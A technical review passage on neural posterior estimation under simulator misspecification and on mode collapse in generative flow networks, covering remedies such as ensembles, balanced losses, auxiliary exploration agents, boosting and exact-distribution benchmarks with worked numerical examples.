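All these tests and the validation loss use simulated data. Kelly and colleagues point out that a low validation loss confirms only that the network works on data from the assumed simulator. The simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. MCMC with a misspecified model still converges to the parameter value that brings the model closest to that process in KL divergence. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this result as wrong but interpretable, and warns that NPE may not give an accurate posterior even for the misspecified model.

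Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured this error with a standard five-parameter model of decision-making, which treats a choice as a random walk that ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. They trained NPE on clean simulated reaction times and tested it on data in which 10% of the responses were contaminants, either fast guesses or slow responses such as those caused by a wandering mind. For each of 100 datasets per condition, they compared 4,000 draws from the network with 4,000 from the MCMC program Stan. Stan used the same uncontaminated model, so an exact sampler would have agreed with it even though the model was wrong.

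| Test data | Median distance between network and Stan | Distance of data summaries from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast and slow combined | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Both columns use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only for identical distributions. Fast guesses increased the network's error about tenfold. Slow responses had a much smaller effect, and their range of errors overlapped the range for clean data. On clean data the network and Stan agreed almost perfectly, so training had not failed in any usual sense.

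The last column comes from a warning system by Schmitt and colleagues, who add a term to the loss that makes the network's summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. Real data whose summaries fall far from that distribution trigger an alarm. In a test with COVID-19 models and a 5% false-alarm rate, the system detected one wrong model only 63% of the time from a single time series, but nearly every time from five.

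NPE can give a reasonable answer even when the simulator is misspecified. In a toy example from Kelly and colleagues, the observed variance was close to zero, but the assumed model could not produce a variance below 1. NPE still settled near the most sensible parameter value, while a related method that learns the likelihood instead of the posterior ended up at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues say it is hard to predict how either method will behave.

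### Ensembles and conservative training

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to train several networks and average their posteriors. Hermans and colleagues found that an average of five networks, all trained on the same simulations, consistently had higher coverage than a typical single network. The networks' posteriors differ where the simulations don't constrain them well, which makes the average wider. Some ensembles were still overconfident, and training each network on a resampled set of simulations did not always help. If only one of five networks captures a peak in the posterior, that peak has about a fifth of its correct weight in the average.

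Another approach changes the loss but not its optimum. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) adds a balance condition to NRE, which requires the classifier to give the correct label the same average probability for matching pairs as for shuffled ones. The exact classifier already meets this condition, but with few simulations the condition favours wider posteriors. The method was conservative on every benchmark and at every simulation budget tested. *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended it to NPE.

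Balancing NPE has since proved less dependable. When Laplante and colleagues compared methods on four benchmarks, balanced NPE was overconfident on two with few simulations and too conservative on two with many. They suggest that the balancing term relies on the network's own posterior, which is inaccurate early in training.

When very few simulations are available, Delaunoy proposes averaging the network's output over a distribution of weights. He chooses the starting distribution so that this average is approximately the simulator's prior before training. The averaged network therefore starts out calibrated, and training on the simulations moves it towards the posterior. An ordinary starting distribution did not have this property.

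Laplante and colleagues instead minimize the worst loss over all data distributions within a distance ε of the simulated pairs. Their practical version of the loss is

average loss + ε × (root-mean-square slope of the loss as x and θ change)

A narrow spike has a steep slope, so the second term discourages overconfident fits. In a cosmology test with 900 simulated universes for training and 100 for testing, standard NPE was severely overconfident. The new method's coverage was closest to the correct level, and it best predicted the held-out parameters. But with only 100 test universes, a measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. On the predator–prey benchmark with 1,024 simulations, the method remained slightly overconfident. It also takes longer to use, since choosing ε and retraining raised the total time from 93 seconds for one training run to 1,521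 seconds.

The method's theorem shows that the error in expected coverage is at most the square root of half the average forward KL, so an average of 0.02 nats keeps it within 10 percentage points. Users can't measure this KL directly, because the loss differs from it by an unknown constant. For a large enough ε, the worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the full average loss. But the ε that would guarantee this is far too conservative in practice, so Laplante and colleagues choose a value by testing on further simulations. With an ε chosen that way, the theorem no longer guarantees that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss.

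### Correcting the sampler after training

Users can correct the network's draws with importance sampling instead of improving the network. Each draw gets a weight equal to its prior times likelihood, divided by the probability with which the network drew it, so overproduced explanations count for less. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) argues that forward KL suits this correction because it penalizes a network for assigning little probability to regions with posterior mass. When data were scarce or of mixed types, its network gave lower errors after correction than one fitted with reverse KL, and took less total time. When data were plentiful, the final errors were similar.

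Reweighting can't restore an explanation that the network never draws. In the three-theory example with weights 6, 3 and 1, a sampler that draws A and B with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 gives every draw a weight of 9. Success is usually measured by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. Here it equals the full number of draws, although theory C is missing. A sampler that draws all three theories with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an effective sample size of only 94% of its draws, yet reweighting them gives the correct posterior.

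*Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) found that the network's posterior was too far from the true one for reweighting to work on some datasets, and a standard check on extreme weights flagged the problem. When the likelihood is unavailable, the weights must come from a second trained network. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) uses such a network and clips the largest weights to keep the result stable. The sampler was sometimes slightly overconfident before correction, and the correction tended to make the posterior slightly too wide.

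None of this corrects for a misspecified simulator. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that many methods for that problem give up amortization, for example by using the observed data during training. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) concentrates training on simulations that resemble the observed data, so the network extrapolates less. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns a model of the mismatch between simulator and reality, and reports better calibration on misspecified benchmarks.

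### Prior-data fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks use the same kind of loss but predict new observations directly, without estimating parameters. A transformer trains on millions of synthetic datasets drawn from a prior and learns to predict a held-out value in each from the rest. *Position* (2025), a paper advocating these networks, explains that minimizing the loss brings the network's predictions towards the exact Bayesian ones. If the predictions are exact, sampling further observations from them and adding these to the data should leave the network's prediction unchanged on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) cites evidence that transformers depart substantially from this rule, and therefore uses the network only for the first step of its calculation. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular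 Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested a related rule on networks that predict entries in tables. For example, they predicted a wine's quality without its colour, then compared this with the average of the predictions for red and white, weighted by the network's own probabilities for each colour. Every model they tested gave inconsistent predictions on every dataset. For TabFM, the most consistent classifier overall, the average gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.031 across ten datasets, but in the worst single case the two predicted probabilities of an outcome differed by 0.76. The two calculations use tables with different columns, so even an exact Bayesian predictor could show some gap, and the test measures error relative to the true data distribution, not to the Bayesian posterior.

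## Generative flow networks when a high-reward region is hard to reach

In neural posterior estimation, the simulator supplies draws from every peak in proportion to its posterior share. A generative flow network instead learns an object's reward only when a training path ends at that object, and in on-policy training the network generates those paths itself. If it rarely reaches a high-reward region, it gets little of the data that would correct this undersampling.

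### A large reward at the end of a chain

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) illustrates the problem with a line of states. At each state, the sampler either stops and collects that state's reward or moves to the next. Rewards are large at the first and last states and small in between. An untrained sampler stops or moves on with equal probability, so it completes 20 steps with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million draws. The experiment used 100 states, so an untrained sampler would reach the last one about once in 10^30 draws.

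Training at first makes the far end even harder to reach. The two end states each had a reward of 101, and the 98 states between them each had a reward of 1. Suppose the sampler has visited only the first state and the next ten. To sample these 11 states in proportion to their rewards, it must stop at the first state with probability 101/111, or 91%. It would then move past the first state in only 9% of its draws, compared with half for the untrained sampler.

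The sampler makes slow progress because it also learns to spread its remaining draws evenly over the small rewards, instead of stopping half the time at each. This is probably why the on-policy run reached the last state after about 190,000 paths rather than 10^30. A fully trained sampler would stop at the first state in 101/300 (34%) of draws. The run had not converged after 200,000 paths, even though the chain has no branches and the sampler used a separate adjustable number for each state instead of a neural network.

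Malek and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a standard test grid with high rewards near its corners. If we read their error figures as averages over the grid's cells, on-policy training had a total error of about 1.5, out of a maximum of 2, on all six two-dimensional grids. A sampler that draws from only one of four equal corners would have a total error of exactly 1.5.

### A low loss with a theory missing

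The three-theory example shows why the training loss doesn't reveal such a failure. Suppose the sampler draws A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3, and C once in a million draws, and Z equals 9.

| Theory | Reward R(x) | Sampler p(x) | Z p(x) / R(x) | Squared log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 135 |

The on-policy loss, averaged over the sampler's own draws, is 135 × 0.000001, or about 0.000135. The average over the three theories with equal weight is about 45. The earlier sampler, which drew the three theories with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, had an on-policy loss of about 0.05, so by this measure it looks more than 300 times worse than a sampler that almost never draws C. With batches of 1,000 draws, about 999 in every 1,000 batches would contain no C and have a loss of zero.

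Learning Z makes the error harder to detect. Training moves Z to 9, below the true total of 10, because that removes the error on the theories the sampler does draw. If Z stayed at 10, the log-ratios for A and B would both be 0.105, and the on-policy loss would be 0.011, about eighty times higher.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe the general case by dividing paths into those that lead to easy regions and those that lead to hard ones:

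average loss = (share of easy paths × their average loss) + (share of hard paths × their average loss)

Training usually reduces the loss on easy paths first. The remaining loss is the loss on hard paths multiplied by their share of the training data, which may be tiny. Zero on-policy loss provably guarantees correct rewards only for objects the sampler can draw. For every other object, the reward implied by the network is zero.

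Equal weighting would expose the error on C, but it is seldom possible outside small examples, because there are usually too many finished objects to list and many combinations of pieces may be invalid.

### Why on-policy training follows reverse KL

The table's on-policy loss and reverse KL both give C almost no weight. Their gradients differ only by a factor of two, as Whitammer and colleagues prove in a few lines.

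Write F(τ) for the probability that the forward policy follows path τ. Write B(τ) for the target probability of that path, which is R(x) times the backward probabilities, divided by the total reward. The log-ratio inside trajectory balance is then

δ(τ) = log [ F(τ) / B(τ) ] + log [ Z / total ]

Let ∇ denote the gradient with respect to the forward policy's parameters. For a given path, the gradient of δ² is 2δ ∇log F. Averaging this over the sampler's own paths gives

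2 Σ F(τ) log [ F(τ) / B(τ) ] ∇log F(τ) + 2 log [ Z / total ] Σ F(τ) ∇log F(τ)

The last sum is zero because its terms are the gradients ∇F(τ) of probabilities that always add up to 1. Differentiating the reverse KL, Σ F log(F/B), gives the first sum without the factor of 2, plus the same zero sum. The average trajectory balance gradient is therefore twice the reverse KL gradient.

In the example, C's log-ratio is −11.6. The magnitude of its contribution to the average gradient with respect to log p(C) is 2 × 11.6 × 0.000001, or about 0.00002. With equal numbers of draws from each theory, it would be about 7.7. On-policy training therefore penalizes a missing mode only weakly, as reverse KL does. The reverse KL penalty for missing a mode of mass e is −ln(1 − e).

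The equivalence holds for any value of Z, since a wrong Z makes individual gradients noisier but does not change their average. It covers only the forward policy, because when the backward policy also learns from the sampler's own paths, its average gradient comes from a different loss. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds a wider family of losses around the same connection, for both on-policy and off-policy data.

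The equivalence no longer holds when the data are off-policy. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, reverse KL can use paths from another source only if each path is weighted by its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the source. If the source draws the three theories equally often, A, B and C get weights of 2, 1 and 0.000003. These weights restore the on-policy average, so C again contributes almost nothing to it.

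Trajectory balance uses no such weights, so each theory counts in the loss in proportion to how often the source supplies it. When training falls short of the optimum, the source therefore determines which errors training reduces most.

Off-policy data help only if they come from the neglected regions. A replay buffer, which stores old paths for reuse, may hold paths from a tiny part of the space. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) identifies repeated training on such paths as one cause of mode collapse in language models trained as flow networks.

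### Random exploration and Thompson sampling

The simplest way to get off-policy training paths is to add noise to the sampler. With ε-noisy exploration, paths follow the current policy but take a uniformly random action with probability ε. Tempering instead flattens the policy's probabilities at every step. Neither helps much on a long chain, because even a uniformly random policy completes 20 steps only once in a million attempts. Malek and colleagues report that neither was enough on their chain.

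*Boosted GFlowNets* tests different noise levels, ε, with a sampler that takes 30 steps on a grid of 961 cells. The error is the difference between the sampler's distribution and the target. On a target with eight peaks, an ε of 0.3 reduced the average error from 0.0018 to 0.0010, but an ε of 0.5 gave 0.0017. On a target with two rings, the error was 0.0016 or 0.0017 at every noise level.

Noise had a much larger effect in the same paper's search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes. A single on-policy network found an average of 33 distinct peptides with a predicted activity of at least 94%. With an ε of 0.1, the average was about 70,000, although the standard deviation over five runs was about 105,000. With an ε of 0.3, the average was about 5,000.

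Thompson sampling directs exploration towards regions where several policies disagree. Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets*, gave one network several output layers, each defining its own forward policy. For each training path, the method picks one policy at random and follows it to the end. Each policy then trains on a random subset of the paths, which keeps the policies from becoming identical too soon. They all share a backward policy, so they have the same optimum.

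On sequences of 120 bits, this method found 60% more modes than on-policy training, tempering or ε-noisy exploration, and took about 15% more computing time. It also converged faster on a 64 × 64 grid with many peaks. But the grid's rewards were not sparse, so the test did not involve a long path through states with almost no reward. In the chain, all the policies could favor stopping early because none had been trained on a path that reached the far end.

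*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss instead of the source of paths. Existing losses weight the forward and backward policies equally, and the new loss makes this weighting adjustable. Networks trained with it found up to ten times as many modes on benchmarks that included bit sequences and molecules.

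### Auxiliary agents and divergent trajectory balance

An auxiliary agent is a second flow network that collects training paths for the main one. Malek and colleagues train theirs on the reward

auxiliary reward = original reward + λ × main network's loss

where λ sets the weight of the loss. Paths that the main network models badly thus become more attractive to the auxiliary agent. The main network trains on a mixture of these paths and its own, which helps it retain the modes it already knows.

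They compared this method with on-policy training and with a sibling agent, an earlier kind of auxiliary network that is rewarded for novelty. One task was to build balanced strings of parentheses, with a high reward only for complete, valid strings. The table gives the error in the total probability assigned to such strings.

| String length | On-policy | Sibling agent | Loss-guided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
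| 16 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

On-policy training succeeded at length 24 even though it had failed on shorter strings. In the final test, it produced 15,309 distinct valid strings, while the loss-guided method produced 7,770. An exact sampler would produce about 15,400 in 16,000 draws and about 7,850 in 8,000, so the gap may only reflect different numbers of test draws.

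At length 48, the loss-guided method produced 7,553 distinct valid strings and on-policy training produced 54. But about 1.3 trillion valid strings of that length exist. A sampler that never drew half of them could score just as well on both measures if it gave their probability to the other half.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to sample causal graphs from a Bayesian posterior. With 13 variables, the sampled graphs had an average of 63.0 wrong edges (standard deviation 4.5) under the loss-guided method and 64.2 (standard deviation 3.1) under on-policy training.

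An auxiliary agent can waste paths on regions that the main network already models well. In *Avoid What You Know* (February 2026), Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues try to prevent this with divergent trajectory balance. For each object x, they compare the actual reward with the reward implied by the main network, Z p(x). If the implied reward is at least α times the actual one, the auxiliary agent's target probability for x is zero. For all other objects, the target probability is proportional to the reward, or to a power of it.

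In the three-theory example, the main network's implied rewards for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0.000009. With α = 0.2, a value used in the experiments, A and B pass the threshold, so a fully trained exploration network would draw only C, and its Z would be 1. The method divides the training weight between the two networks in proportion to their Z values, here 9 to 1. C then gets a tenth of the weight, and the main network's average loss rises from 0.000135 to about 13.5. Once p(C) reaches roughly 0.02, C also passes the threshold and the exploration network stops targeting it. By then the main network draws C often enough to correct the remaining error itself.

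In the peptide search, this method found about ten times as many distinct active peptides as the best competing method. It also fit the target more closely than ε-noisy exploration and two kinds of auxiliary agent, both on a 16 × 16 grid and in a random-walk task.

The exploration network can itself get stuck. Dall'Antonia and colleagues proved that if both networks have collapsed onto the same set of objects and α is below 1, the average gradient pushes the exploration network out of that set. However, both networks assign probabilities by softmax, so the strength of the push is proportional to the probability of leaving. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how long escape takes.

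### Boosting and mixtures of flow networks

Boosting trains networks one after another. *Boosted GFlowNets* freezes the first network and subtracts its implied rewards from the actual ones. In the three-theory example, this leaves rewards of 0 for A and B and almost exactly 1 for C. A second network trained on this remainder would draw only C, with a Z of 1. Sampling from the first network 90% of the time and from the second 10% of the time then gives the correct posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

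Without random noise, adding one network reduced the average error on the two-ring target from 0.0017 to 0.00026. On the eight-peak target, adding two networks reduced the error only from 0.0018 to 0.0013. The peptide results depended on how training accounted for the earlier networks. One version subtracts their implied rewards from the target, and the other adds them to the new network's output. The two versions are equivalent at the optimum, but at a noise level of 0.3, the subtracting version found about 60,000 peptides with two networks, while the adding version found 163. A single network found about 5,000.

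The theorems for boosting show that a new network has no effect where the earlier networks already match the reward, but they do not guarantee that the new network will find the reward the earlier ones missed. Training also takes more computation with each added network, because it generally has to sample backward paths from every earlier one.

In *Mixture of GFlowNets* (October 2026), Younis, Viviano and colleagues train their networks in parallel and argue that drawing more paths from one policy is a poor way to find distant modes. In the chain, 64 times as many draws from an untrained sampler would extend its reach by only six steps, since 2^6 = 64. Separate networks help only if they miss different regions.

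Their method therefore trains a classifier to divide the objects among the networks. Each network's reward for an object is the original reward multiplied by the share the classifier assigns to it. An object's shares add up to 1, so combining the networks in proportion to their Z values gives the exact target if every network has reached its optimum. In one version, a network also sends some of its paths to whichever network the classifier assigns the objects at their ends.

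Younis and colleagues compared methods using the same total of 262 million paths for each. One task was to design plant genomes. It had 1,024 known optimal solutions and a reward based on a genetic map of wheat. With 64 networks, the version that exchanges paths found 39% of the optima, compared with 31% for independent networks and 20% for 64 copies of one network that shared their gradients. Without the exchange, that version did no better than independent networks.

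Another experiment tested whether the combined sampler had the right proportions. Four networks trained on a grid with 1,024 equal modes each covered a different subset, but together they spread their draws almost evenly over all the modes, with a KL divergence from the target of 0.00015. The learned Z values can therefore be accurate enough to combine the networks correctly, at least on a task where the networks together find every mode.

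On a grid with a few small, distant modes, adding networks did not help, because the difficulty was reaching any mode at all. Only an earlier method, which trains a single network on paths from randomly mutated copies, found every mode, and only with up to eight networks in total.

### What the user has to know in advance

None of these methods needs the locations of the modes, but each has settings that affect how well it explores. Only methods that assume some structure in the reward can draw conclusions about objects that no path has reached. Larouche and Durand (2026), in *Signal from Structure*, assume that the reward is submodular, which means that adding an item to a larger set increases the reward by no more than adding it to a smaller one. The reward of the set {a, b, c} is then at most

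R({c}) − R(∅) + R({a, b})

where ∅ is the empty set. If these three rewards are 4, 0 and 7, the unseen set has a reward of at most 11. Their method trains on such upper bounds as well as on observed rewards. But a bound can be far above the true reward, and a prior multiplied by a likelihood is not in general submodular.

| Remedy | What the user must set or know | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
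| Random exploration | Noise level; the best value varies by task | Long routes stay improbable |
| Thompson sampling | Number of policies and how much data they share | Every policy can miss the same region |
| Loss-guided agent | Weight of the loss, set separately for each size of causal graph | Loss is unknown where no path has gone |
| Boosting | Number of networks and when to add each one | The new network may not reach the remaining reward |
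| Divergent trajectory balance | Threshold α and the power applied to the reward | A collapsed exploration network may escape slowly |
| Mixture of flow networks | Number of networks | No gain if the first arrival at any mode is the difficulty |
| Submodular bounds | That the reward is submodular, and the rewards of unfinished objects | Loose bounds can distort the target |

Many of the comparisons count modes found at any time during training. This count suits someone who only wants candidate drugs, because they can keep a list of everything found during the search. It does not measure whether the sampler draws each explanation in the right proportion after training ends, which a posterior sampler has to do.

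## Generative flow networks tested where the exact answer can be computed

To check whether a sampler draws objects in the right proportions, we need the true proportions, which we can calculate when the space is small enough to score every object and add up the rewards. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, built a set of such tasks and found that trained flow networks drew low-reward objects too often, even after training on more samples than the space had objects. Researchers have since repeated these tasks with stricter measures of error and newer training methods, and have run similar tests on posteriors over causal graphs.

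### Comparing the mean reward with the true mean

Results from an earlier molecule task had suggested the problem. In an exact sampler, a molecule with 100 times the reward of another appears 100 times as often, so a plot of log probability against log reward has a slope of 1. The measured slope was 0.58, which means the molecule would appear only about 14 times as often.

Shen and colleagues used five tasks. In SIX6, the sampler builds one of 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA strings, and the reward comes from laboratory measurements of how strongly each string binds to a human protein. PHO4 is a similar task for a yeast protein, with 1,048,576 possible ten-letter strings. In QM9 and sEH, the sampler assembles small molecules from blocks, with 58,765 and 34,012,224 possible results respectively. The fifth task, Bag, is an artificial problem about collecting matching items.

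For each task, they compared the average reward of the sampler's draws with the exact sampler's average, the sum of π(x)R(x) over all objects. In the three-theory example with weights 6, 3 and 1, the exact average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A sampler that draws all three theories equally often averages 3.33, or 72% of the exact average.

On SIX6, trajectory balance reached 98.0% of the true mean after drawing 800,000 samples, over twelve times the number of strings in the space. On PHO4 it reached only 78.3%. It matched the true mean on the other three tasks, including sEH, where it needed about 730,000 samples, equivalent to 2% of the space. The size of the space therefore doesn't explain which tasks were hard.

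### Why poor candidates appear too often

Because a sampler's probabilities add up to 1, its mean reward can fall below the true mean only if it gives too much probability to low-reward candidates and too little to higher-reward ones.

An untrained network chooses each step almost at random, so it draws mostly poor candidates, which are usually far more numerous than good ones. Shen and colleagues give the example of molecules that bind ten times as strongly as others but are a thousand times rarer. If the reward is the cube of the binding strength, each strong binder has a thousand times the reward of a weak one, so an exact sampler would draw from both groups equally often. An untrained sampler draws a strong binder only about once in a thousand attempts. Training has to lower the probability of a very large number of weak binders, and the mean reward rises slowly as it does so.

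A missing mode is a different fault and can raise the mean reward. A sampler that omits theory C but is otherwise correct has a mean reward of 5, above the true 4.6. If the posterior has two equally good modes, omitting one leaves the mean unchanged. The mean falls only when the missing mode has a higher reward than the rest.

The training loss also differs between the two faults. The sampler that almost never drew theory C had an on-policy loss of 0.000135. A sampler that draws all three theories equally often has an on-policy loss of about 0.54, even with the value of Z that minimizes the loss, because the theories it overproduces appear in its own draws. Oversampling can therefore persist even when the training data contain many examples of it.

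Matching the mean does not prove the distribution is right. A sampler that draws theory A 72% of the time, theory C 28% of the time and theory B never has a mean reward of exactly 4.6. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a network could match the mean while getting the probability of every object wrong. They also compared the full distribution of sampled rewards with the true one, which would reveal this sampler's error because none of its draws has a reward of 3. But no test based only on rewards can detect that a sampler has dropped one of two objects with equal rewards.

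### The credit assignment problem

How the network divides an object's flow among its paths doesn't matter at the training optimum. Before training reaches that point, different divisions can lead to different errors because the network has to generalize to objects it hasn't seen.

Shen and colleagues argue that standard training spreads the flow in a way that generalizes badly. Their example is a sampler that builds strings by adding letters at either end, so an eight-letter string has 128 possible paths. Suppose two strings have the same high reward because they share a four-letter substring. A sampler that usually built this substring first would also tend to produce other strings containing it, including good ones not encountered in training.

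An eight-letter string contains five four-letter substrings, and every path passes through exactly one of them. The numbers of paths through them, in order of position, are 8, 32, 48, 32 and 8. If the backward policy is uniform, every path gets the same flow, so the shared substring gets 37.5% of the flow if it is in the middle of the string but 6% if it is at either end. Averaged over positions, it gets one fifth, no more than a substring unrelated to the reward.

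A learned backward policy could direct more flow through the shared substring, but training doesn't favour this. Shen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of trajectory balance that stores a separate number for each path and trains only on the two strings. They proved that an average update adds more flow to the four competing substrings than to the shared one, unless the shared one already carries at least as much as the four combined. Paths with more flow appear more often in training and so gain even more flow.

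### Three changes to training

Shen and colleagues tested three changes. The simplest, prioritized replay, adds training batches in which half the objects come from the top 10% of rewards found so far. This trains the network more on candidates that it draws too rarely.

A standard policy network takes the current string and outputs a probability for each action. With relative edge flows, the network instead scores each possible next string, and the sampler chooses among them in proportion to these scores. What the network has learned about a promising string then applies to new routes to that string. This approach takes more computation because every possible next string needs its own score.

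Guided trajectory balance addresses credit assignment directly. It replaces the backward probabilities in the loss with a guide, g, which assigns a probability to each path leading to a given object. The new condition is

Z × P_F(path) = g(path | x) × R(x)

The guide scores each substring of x by the average reward of the other strings seen so far that contain it, and gives higher probability to paths through substrings with high scores. These probabilities sum to 1 for each x, so the proof for ordinary trajectory balance still applies if the condition holds on every path.

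The forward policy depends only on the current string, so no forward policy can satisfy the condition on every path if the guide requires choices that depend on earlier steps. Shen and colleagues therefore propose fitting a backward policy to the guide and then training the forward policy against that backward policy, which keeps the exact optimum. In their experiments, they generally preferred to use the guide directly, but the proof of exactness doesn't cover this approach when the condition can't be met.

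The table shows results averaged over three runs. Percentages are the final mean reward relative to the true mean. Round counts are the number of rounds, each with 16 new samples, that a method took to match the true mean.

| Training method | Bag | SIX6 | PHO4 | QM9 | sEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 13,820 rounds | 98.0% | 78.3% | 8,405 rounds | 45,840 rounds |
| With prioritized replay | 20,575 rounds | 97.3% | 80.2% | 4,735 rounds | 19,390 rounds |
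| With replay and relative edge flows | 8,880 rounds | 97.2% | 79.6% | 5,630 rounds | 9,920 rounds |
| Guided, with replay and relative edge flows | 7,440 rounds | 4,560 rounds | 73% | 98.5% | 5,570 rounds |

The guided version was the only one to match the true mean on SIX6, and it was about eight times faster than plain trajectory balance on sEH. But it gave the worst result on PHO4, and on QM9 it fell short of a mean that plain trajectory balance reached. Shen and colleagues suggest that the guide's benefit depends on how much of the reward comes from substructures, and that the guide may overfit. Replay and relative edge flows made training on sEH much faster but raised the PHO4 result by at most two percentage points.

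Credit assignment can't be the only cause of the shortfall. In another SIX6 experiment, the sampler could add letters only at the end of the string, so each string had only one path to it and there was no choice about how to divide the flow. Trajectory balance still reached only 97.3% of the true mean.

### Exact distances and policy-based training

Total variation distance is a stricter measure than the mean reward. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each object's probability under the sampler and its true probability. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest error the sampler makes in the probability of any set of objects. The sampler that never drew theory B but matched the mean reward has a total variation distance of 0.3.

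Two papers from 2026 use this measure to test policy-based training, which minimizes reverse KL with methods from reinforcement learning. When each object has one path, these methods maximize the ELBO, the average of log R(x) − log p(x) over the sampler's draws. Trajectory balance has to learn the total reward, Z, and trains inefficiently while its estimate of Z is poor. Policy-based methods don't need Z, but they usually train a second network to estimate how well the current sampler will do from each partly built object.

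Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, propose a new way to train this estimate, V. For any stretch of a path from a partial object s to a later one s′, they require that, on average over the sampler's paths,

V(s) + log(forward probability of the stretch) = V(s′) + log(backward probability of the stretch)

For a finished object, V is the logarithm of its reward. If the condition holds for every stretch, V(s) equals the logarithm of the correct flow through s, minus the KL divergence between the sampler's remaining paths and the correct ones. The estimate therefore measures the sampler's error from each partial object onwards.

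On SIX6, PHO4, QM9 and sEH, this method converged faster and ended closer to the target than subtrajectory balance, which applies the flow-balance loss to stretches of a path. It was only slightly better than an earlier policy-based method. Niu and colleagues also added a local search for high-reward strings, which found more of them in the same number of training steps but worsened the match to the target distribution on every task except PHO4.

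*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of samples and uses clipping to discourage large changes. An earlier attempt to use PPO, in the first paper on flow networks, was unsuccessful. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues explain that this attempt targeted the wrong distribution because it left out the −log p(x) term, which rewards variety.

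In the three-theory example, a sampler that always draws A has an average log reward of 1.79, while the exact sampler has 1.40. With the missing entropy term included, the exact sampler scores 2.30 and the other still scores 1.79. The term must also have a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.5, the best sampler would draw theories in proportion to their squared rewards, with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In standard PPO, this weight is adjustable. The new version, Ent-PPO, fixes it at 1 and adds rewards for intermediate steps to account for multiple paths.

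Zykova-Myzina and colleagues measured total variation distance on SIX6, on a string version of QM9 with 161,051 objects and on a four-dimensional grid with 160,000 cells. Ent-PPO matched or outperformed the flow-network losses on all three. TRPO, an older policy-based method, performed worse than in earlier published tests, mainly because the new tests lowered the reward between the grid's peaks from 0.01 to 0.001, which makes the peaks harder to find. Niu and colleagues also used 0.01 in their grid experiments, so their grid results come from the easier version of the problem.

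### A two-sided check on a larger space

For spaces too large to list, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues computed two averages of the log-ratio between a path's target weight and its probability under the sampler. The average over the sampler's paths is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals log Z minus the reverse KL. The average over paths to objects drawn from the target is the evidence upper bound (EUBO), which equals log Z plus the forward KL. Subtracting the ELBO from the EUBO gives the sum of the two KL divergences. This doesn't require Z, but it does require samples from the target.

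They obtained nearly exact samples from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. The model here is a 16 × 16 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, with 2^256 possible arrangements. When neighbouring spins are strongly coupled, the distribution has two peaks of equal probability, one with nearly all spins up and one with nearly all spins down.

| Training method, strong coupling | ELBO | EUBO | Difference |
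|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 309.53 | 525.82 | 216.29 |
| Trajectory balance | 310.47 | 310.51 | 0.04 |
| Ent-PPO, two updates per batch | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.03 |

The sampler trained with detailed balance had collapsed onto one of the two peaks, so its average spin had a magnitude of almost 1 when the correct value is 0. Its ELBO was still within 1 nat of the others, because omitting half the probability adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the reverse KL. Its EUBO was more than 200 nats too high. At a weaker coupling, the two bounds differed by 0.55 nats for trajectory balance and 0.35 for Ent-PPO.

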